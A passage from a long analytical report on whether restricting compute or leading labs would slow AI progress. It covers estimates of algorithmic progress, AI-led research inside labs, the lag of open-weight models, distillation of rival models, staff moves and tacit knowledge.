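Suppose everyone outside the five leading labs has a combined rate of 0.5 a year, the same as one leading lab. The first discovery then comes after four months on average with no restrictions, and after two years if governments stop all five labs. Outsiders would also have fewer successes to imitate, so their rate might fall. But the outsiders would include any researchers who left the five labs to continue their work elsewhere and, if only the United States imposed the rule, DeepSeek and Moonshot. If the outsiders' combined rate were 2.5 a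 year, the same as the five labs' combined rate, stopping all five would delay the first discovery by only about ten weeks on average.

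## Few large advances or many small ones? Where algorithmic progress comes from

How much a government gains by delaying a discovery also depends on how much the discovery improves AI. The case against chokepoints is stronger if AI methods improve through hundreds of small refinements than if a handful of ideas account for most of the progress.

### Small steps in older industries

In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), the economist Samuel Hollander worked out why production costs had fallen at Du Pont's rayon plants. At most of the plants, minor technical changes had together saved more than major ones.

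Robert Allen's *Collective Invention* (1983) describes something similar in ironmaking. Between the 1850s and the 1870s, firms in the Cleveland district of northern England increased the height of their blast furnaces from about 50 feet to 80 or more. They also raised the temperature of the air they blew in from about 600°F to 1,400°F, which saved fuel. A firm would build a furnace slightly taller than the last one and tell its competitors how well it worked. Closing any one ironworks would probably have done little to slow these improvements.

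Software has also improved a great deal, but very unevenly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reviews several attempts to measure this. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made one important class of planning software 50 times faster, and better hardware made it another 20 times faster. In another study, logic-solving programs from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. But in a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, many had stagnated while others had improved enormously, so a steady average can hide a few big jumps.

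### How fast do AI methods improve?

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 6 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a given score and a new one needs 2 × 10^20, the gain is 3. In principle gains multiply, so adding another method with a gain of 2 would raise the combined gain to 6.

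Ho and colleagues estimated the overall rate from about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which a given model size and a given amount of text become more effective each year:

L = (A ÷ N^α)·e^(−a·t) + (B ÷ D^β)·e^(−b·t)

Here L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters, D the amount of training text and t the time in years. The rates a and b represent improvements in methods over time, and the remaining letters are constants. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

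This study is the source of the widely cited figure of a 22,000-fold gain in about a decade. Later papers usually give the period as 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated the figure for 2014 to 2023. They described it as a naive extrapolation and did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. Developers also increased the compute they actually used about a million-fold over the same period, and this increase probably contributed more to performance than better methods did.

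More recent estimates are mostly higher and no more precise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds central estimates from about 3× to 20× a year, with error bars from 1.1× to 300×. Its author, who also worked on the 2024 study, guesses 10× a year including post-training, and gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4× from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Over three years, 3× a year compounds to 27× and 20× a year to 8,000×, so nobody can say with much confidence how fast a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective.

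The estimates differ partly because data is scarce. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon score too high on a benchmark for it to show further improvement. Some researchers pick a level of performance and fit a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. When there are only two or three such models, the line can have almost any slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply a fivefold improvement every month, which compounds to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year.

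Statistical models like the one above make better use of the data but need stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimate. Most estimates also leave out much of post-training. By one estimate, the early reasoning models alone raised scores on science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

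### Better methods or better data?

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better training data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Epoch AI finds the argument fairly convincing. Developers once trained on more or less whatever text they could collect. They now filter that text heavily, generate more with other models and spend billions of dollars a year on data. Millidge thinks algorithms had begun to contribute more by 2025, notably through reinforcement learning. But he counts reinforcement learning as partly a data breakthrough, since it works only when a model already succeeds at some of the tasks.

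Patel and Han tested the idea directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a public training recipe and a public text collection for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12.0× gain and better recipes gave 3.7×. Changing both together gave about 1.57× a year, or roughly 15× over six years, well below the 44× obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

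Small models have little capacity to spare for useless text, so they benefit more from careful filtering than large ones probably would. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that the recipes hardly mattered. They think research on models contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible, because it prevented numerical breakdowns and memory shortages. An experiment that compares models at a fixed, small amount of compute can't measure that contribution.

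Data can make progress more or less concentrated. Anyone could download the collections that Patel and Han used, but a company that pays experts to write and grade new examples can keep those examples to itself. Training on data from other models also makes some followers look more efficient than they are. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

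### Two changes that pay off at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to trace the gains to particular methods. It starts with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a model, often with an older version, and measure how much more compute the model then needs to perform as well.

These tests used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. A better optimiser, the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training, raised efficiency by a factor of 1.67. A better way of representing word order raised it by a factor of 1.44. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and moving it from after each layer to before it raised efficiency by a factor of 1.87. Different schedules for how much the weights are adjusted changed efficiency by less than 5%.

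The combined gain was smaller than the individual gains implied. Researchers usually assume that such gains multiply, which would give a 21.7-fold total here, including the switch from the LSTM, an earlier design that reads text one piece at a time. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, they measured only a 7.9-fold gain. They suggest that swapping a single part exaggerates its importance. A Model T engine might work far worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit it.

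Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token) raises the small-scale total to about 76. That is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

To look for the missing progress, they trained both designs at many sizes, the Transformers from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Both improved smoothly with compute C, but at different rates:

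Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2·C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7·C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the estimated floor on loss. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer. Each time the Transformer's compute rises tenfold, the LSTM's has to rise by a factor of 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about 24, so the gain from switching to a Transformer grows about 2.4-fold. By contrast, a Transformer with several parts reverted to older versions improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those refinements gave about the same gain at every size tested.

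The other change that matters more at scale is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on a bigger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model and data should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model, Chinchilla, to show it. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting the balance improves efficiency by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24.

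They then extended the trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the training compute of a notable model in 2023 but well below that year's largest runs. Because gains multiply, they used logarithms to calculate each one's share of the total.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Base-10 logarithm | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
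| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain, measured in logarithms. Without them, the gain would be 2.6-fold.

### How far can anyone trust the extrapolation?

The largest models in these experiments used around 10^17 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to about 100,000 times that compute. Over that range, a small error in a slope leads to a very large error in the result. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't hold those results fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two big changes still accounted for most of the progress in each case, so the conclusion about their share is more reliable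 than the estimated total of 3,360.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and nobody has put the same effort into large LSTMs. Better training settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

Even if the extrapolation is right, Ho's figure is 6.5 times as large as 3,360. Better data could explain some of the gap, and so could many small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and leaves out post-training. It therefore can't show that small improvements contribute only 12% of progress at a frontier lab today.

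Other research suggests that scale might matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant 2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies that found gains of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, though they disagree on its size. Forethought also thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning probably works better at scale, because a small model may almost never produce a correct answer to reward, but nobody has measured this well.

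The result means that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Consider the example of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods but more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Some of the apparent progress from new methods could therefore come from developers using more compute to train Transformers, an architecture Google researchers published in 2017.

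This supports the view that a few ideas matter far more than the rest, but it doesn't show that a few companies own them. Google and DeepMind published both of the big changes, and competitors adopted them. To contain the Transformer, a government would have had to recognise its importance in 2017, before anyone had trained a very large one.

### How much compute does an invention need?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) asks how much compute researchers need to find better methods. He listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail. For each innovation, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

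| Innovation | Purpose | Total operations (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | Basic design of the network | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| FlashAttention | Makes a central part of the Transformer run faster | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

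Eight H100s supply about 8,000 trillion operations a second. The team that invented the Transformer used about 1% of that. A rule that limited every research group to eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the 36 innovations Barnett studied. A rule that limited total operations to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow the discovery of new methods much.

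The compute used to develop new methods is growing, though. Excluding the quarter of innovations that needed almost no operations, the total number of operations used in experiments rose about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will involve about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those with substantial experiments will take 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s is still less than a thousandth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

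Barnett's figures cover only the experiments that researchers published. A team may have tried 20 ideas that failed before it found one that worked, and later teams may have used far more compute to check that the idea held up in larger models. He also had to leave out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the most compute and may use it differently. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have designed smaller experiments, so some of the innovations above his limits might have been possible below them.

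His count also gives every innovation the same weight, although half of the innovations could have produced much more or much less than half of the progress. But the Transformer, the most valuable change in the accounting by Gundlach and colleagues, took little compute to develop, so the limits would not have stopped it.

### Cheap to invent, expensive to use

The two studies are compatible. Eight researchers with one machine could invent the Transformer, but a developer needs a great deal of compute to get its full benefit. If the measured slopes hold at larger sizes, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute gets about a fifteenth of the leader's gain from the same published design. This adds to the disadvantage of having fewer chips.

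Researchers also have to recognise which inventions are worth scaling up, and compute may help research most at this step. At the smallest scales tested, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was less than tenfold, which a team might reasonably have blamed on poor settings. Some methods also look promising in small models and then fail in large ones. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on how often this happens. Other methods might look useless in a small test but be very valuable in a large one, and only a lab that can afford the large test would find out.

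So a university group could still invent the next Transformer, but a rich company would be much more likely to discover how good it was. The company would only need to read the group's paper. This gives large companies an advantage even when science is completely open.

The findings make limits on compute look more useful to a government than the usual figure of 3× a year for algorithmic progress suggests, because some of that progress came from using more compute and would stop if compute stopped growing. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers who kept scaling up, but only 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. That developer's efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so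 a developer who already had it would have gained much less.

Forethought is more pessimistic about restricting research while training runs keep growing. In 2026, even a badly built Transformer would be so much better than an LSTM that someone would surely notice. Larger runs would likewise make other undiscovered methods easier to spot.

Epoch AI points out that models recently improved a great deal in a year when training compute grew little, which is hard to explain if scale accounts for nearly all progress. It thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

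### When AI does the research

AI systems now do a large and growing share of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index of how much of the company's research and development its model Claude carries out. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI divided the work, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

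In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Because Claude supplied the ratings, the rapid rise is probably more reliable than the exact percentage. The index also covers many kinds of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, and people may still choose the direction even if AI does most of the engineering.

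Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees to learn whether AI assistance speeds up progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they found Anthropic's models improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

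The doubling comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

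Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Companies have reason to exaggerate the value of their secrets, but the removals are still some evidence that Anthropic knows useful things its competitors don't.

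AI-led research could favour the labs with the most chips because the AI agents doing the research also run on chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's research output is the square root of the product of its research labour and its compute for experiments. A lab with ten times its rival's compute and the same number of staff then produces about 3.2 times as much. If AI agents replace the staff, and each lab runs agents in proportion to its compute, the larger lab produces ten times as much, and its rival can no longer partly make up for a shortage of chips with talented people.

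AI systems might also make better use of scarce compute if they learn to choose experiments better than people do. If every lab can rent the same model, they can all do more with their chips, and the leader's relative advantage may not change. But if one company keeps a better model for its own researchers, only that company benefits.

Some researchers expect better AI models to find better methods that produce still better models, even with a fixed stock of chips. Progress would accelerate if efficiency more than doubled each time researchers doubled their cumulative effort, and fade if it less than doubled. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Faster measured progress makes acceleration look more likely, but if much of that progress came from larger training runs, research effort contributed less and limited compute could hold progress back. Epoch AI's analysis leans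 towards compute being a strong bottleneck, and gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year.

AI-led research probably shifts progress towards the labs with the most compute, because they can run more agents and test more of the agents' ideas in large models. The best reason to doubt this is again data. According to Patel and Han, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that many past improvements in data were the sort an automated researcher could find by trying different collections of text and measuring the results. If small models are good enough for those tests, a lab with modest compute and a capable automated researcher could find many such improvements.

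## How quickly others catch up: published models, copied outputs and moving staff

AI-led research may favour the labs with the most chips, but that advantage lasts only until rivals copy the results. They were copying quickly in 2026, when the best downloadable models were usually a few months behind the best ones that companies sold access to.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening since October 2025, when Epoch AI put the gap at three months, or about 7 points.

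In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index, one from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. He counted back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
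| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

A follower's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December. If a single company made all the best open models, released one every six months and was always 64 days behind on release day, its average lag would be about five months. Several companies actually take turns, which shortens the average, but measuring the lag on release day could still explain part of the difference between Raschka's 64 days and Epoch AI's four months.

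Some skills take longer to spread. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* puts the best open model in October 2026 about six to seven months behind in hacking and related skills. Open models were also about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute estimates a similar gap in cyber capabilities of four to seven months.

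### Why the true gap may be larger

All these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy access to, and the leading companies have stronger ones. Anthropic, for example, does not offer its Mythos 5 model to the public. If Anthropic had finished Claude Fable 5.1, the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, three months before selling it, Moonshot would have been five months behind what already existed. Followers also hold their models back for testing, so some of this delay cancels out. But the comparisons leave out any model that a company never releases.

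They also describe gaps that have just closed. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Nobody knows yet how long an open model will take to reach 368.

Benchmark scores may also understate how far followers lag. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. Another Interconnects post suggests that the main Artificial Analysis index had become a poor guide to the true frontier. Interconnects also predicts that open models will stay closest in coding, where models can learn from plenty of public code and computers can check the answers.

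The scores are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 by November 2025, five months earlier. At the bottom of its range, Kimi K2.6 would be slightly worse than GPT-5, from August 2025. At the top, it would be better than GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released the month before. Some of the uncertainty probably affects every model alike, so the comparison is more precise than those ranges suggest. Still, a one-month difference between two averages doesn't mean much.

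Open models look more than four months behind when the gap is measured in points rather than time. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

### Published methods

GPT-3 is the best-documented early case of rivals catching up. Ben Cottier traced its spread in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022). OpenAI described the model in May 2020 but kept the weights private. DeepMind had trained a stronger model, Gopher, by the end of 2020 but did not announce it until December 2021. Anyone measuring the gap from public releases during that year would have overestimated OpenAI's lead. Outside researchers could not request the weights of a similarly sized model until Meta released OPT-175B, 23 months after OpenAI described GPT-3.

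Reasoning models spread much faster. DeepSeek's R1 came only about four months after OpenAI's o1. By 2024 many more companies had large clusters and experienced staff, and R1 also took fairly little compute to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1 took 4 × 10^25, though the o1 figure is speculative.

The same essay gives an example from biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

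But Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), put together. Even if a follower understood a new model's methods on the day of its release, the follower might need three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving. The leaders can also copy whatever the followers publish.

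### Open weights

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter in July 2026. OpenRouter customers pay for each model they use and can easily switch, so cheap models probably do better there than elsewhere. Still, many businesses clearly don't need the best model.

Some people who want to cause harm don't need a frontier model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. This cost roughly $1,000 for each of the six releases it tested. Epoch AI had placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier, so a government worried about this sort of attack had that long to prepare, and by October the time had run out.

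Hardware is not much of an obstacle to running slightly weaker models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year.

However, few companies can afford to train a strong open model, and they can stop publishing whenever they like. On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, and the best Chinese one was 93 days behind. If Chinese developers had kept their weights private, the lag for open models would have been almost twice as long. Companies often change their policies on releasing weights. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in 2024 calling open-source AI "the path forward", but by 2026 Meta was moving towards closed models. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success with R1. A rule on releasing weights would therefore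 apply to only a few companies, though most of the important ones are in China.

### Copied outputs

AI companies routinely distil their own models, using the models' answers to train cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models against the American companies' terms of use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes a later letter to the US Senate about another 28.8 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was attributing over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July alone, and accusing seven Chinese labs in total. These numbers depend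 on what Anthropic detects, so they may have grown partly because its detection improved.

Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Moonshot launched Kimi K3 only about five weeks after Fable 5 came out, so if it did use Fable 5's answers, it probably used them late in K3's training.

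In a joint advisory from September 2026, America's NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. They claim that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were released after that period, in August and September 2025, and R1 had been out since January. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the agencies' list is weak evidence about how it made the original R1, the model that first surprised its rivals.

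China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic competes with these labs and campaigns for export controls, so it has reasons to attribute their success to copying.

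#### How much does it help?

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is the closest thing to a comparison group. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the company's founder forbade researchers to distil rivals' models. Several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation have since overtaken ByteDance. This suggests that distillation helps companies catch up, but ByteDance is only one company and could have fallen behind for other reasons.

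Controlled experiments give a better idea of what distillation can transfer. DeepSeek used R1 to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI compares these models with R1 on contest mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
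| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, even the smallest student came fairly close to its teacher, R1. It scored less than half as high as R1 on the harder AIME problems and on the science questions, which need more factual knowledge. A lab could therefore choose a benchmark that makes distillation seem to lose almost no ability. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

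Lambert is more sceptical. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns that Anthropic described in February, enough to improve a model meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, was too small to matter much. He adds that the best models now learn through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to practise on its own attempts. A follower can't get those attempts from a rival, so it still needs chips and engineers who know how to run the training. Training on another model's answers can even make a model worse. Lambert wrote before Anthropic reported the far larger numbers for Alibaba, so he may have underestimated the scale of the copying, but his argument about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on that scale.

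#### The crackdown

Developers who copy a leading model's outputs most want its full reasoning, not just its answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained one student model on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and the second scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning clearly helps limit copying, but the second student still did well. Without the student's score before distillation, it is hard to tell how much it gained from either version.

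Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. What remains may still be enough to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. A cut of that size would leave MiniMax with 1 to 10 billion. But teaching a model to carry out long programming tasks may take much more data than teaching it mathematics, so this comparison could understate how much the defences help.

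The best sign that the defences work is a delay at Z.AI. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed safeguards against distillation for part of the delay, and new limits on overseas computing power could push the release into 2027. But the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If Z.AI is right, its own research made up for some of the setback.

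Distillers also pay for the outputs they copy. Anthropic gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by refusing them, and it warns that they will move to less protected models unless other companies refuse them too.

### Staff, secrecy and theft

*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), by the economist Edwin Mansfield, surveyed 100 American companies. Rivals typically learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and usually knew in some detail how it worked within about a year of its development. Information travelled with employees who changed jobs, and through suppliers, customers and professional contacts. By these standards AI secrets don't leak unusually fast, although a year is a very long time in AI. Mansfield measured when rivals learned how a product worked, which can be long before they are able to make it themselves.

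An AI researcher who changes employers can bring unpublished knowledge, such as which promising ideas failed in a large model. The new employer can skip those experiments. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

But researchers mostly move towards money and compute. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher typically earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, pay at the American labs is still about twice as high. Some people leave rich labs for poorer ones, as when OpenAI staff joined the French company Mistral, but the large labs also hire from universities and smaller competitors. Staff moves probably do more to keep the leading American labs level with one another than to help anyone else catch up.

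Theft could let followers catch up much faster. In March 2023, people posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A careful thief would leave little public evidence, so nobody can say how much theft has contributed to the followers' progress.

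### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Nuclear weapons are the strongest historical case that rivals can struggle even after secrets leak. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories and concluded that designing a weapon takes judgement that people learn by working with experienced colleagues and testing their designs. If experienced designers retired without training successors, a country could partly lose the ability to design weapons, even if it kept all the documents.

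The early history fits this fairly well. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test a copy until August 1949. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but did not test its first bomb until October 1952. Both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, so a lack of know-how explains only part of the delay.

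Training a large model takes judgement. MiniMax and Z.AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could learn everything from papers and copied answers. Lambert says that working out how to use another model's answers is itself a research problem.

But a follower who gets the weights doesn't need that judgement to run the model, and followers can also get some of the know-how from AI models. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and research new model designs. If models become good at this work, a lab with few experienced engineers could get much of the skill it lacks by renting a model.

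### How much of the catching up needs a leader?

A four-month lag is roughly how long followers take to match an existing result, not how long they would take to make the next advance themselves. Matching is easier because the leader has already shown that the result is possible, and a follower can often train on the outputs of the leader's model or hire people who know what worked.

A rough calculation suggests how much time distillation alone might save a follower. Suppose it lets the follower reach a given level with a third of the compute, and that the follower's chips and methods each improve threefold a year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. Without distillation, the follower would reach that level about six months later, or about four months later if methods improved tenfold a year. Either delay would at least double the current four-month lag, but followers still wouldn't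 be years behind.

Knowing that something works may be worth more, and it is harder to withhold. OpenAI could hide o1's reasoning from its customers, but to hide the fact that reasoning models worked, it would have had to keep the whole model secret and give up the revenue from selling it.

If governments slowed all the leading labs at once, followers could still catch up to the last public models by copying, probably within several months. After that, they would have to make their own discoveries with much less compute. Carlsmith estimates that a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years. That seems somewhat too short, because the estimate assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the usual rate. DeepSeek's published methods and Z.AI's latest model suggest that followers would still make progress, but more slowly.

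Slowing only one leader would have much less effect, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all do original research on a large scale and followers can learn from any of them. Closing access to the leaders' models also wouldn't stop followers from distilling open-weight models. Moonshot allegedly distilled OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, among other models, and no company can detect or ban someone who distills a downloaded model on private computers. Controls on distillation can therefore protect only capabilities that no open-weight model has reached yet.

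## Does control over chips hold in practice? The record of export controls

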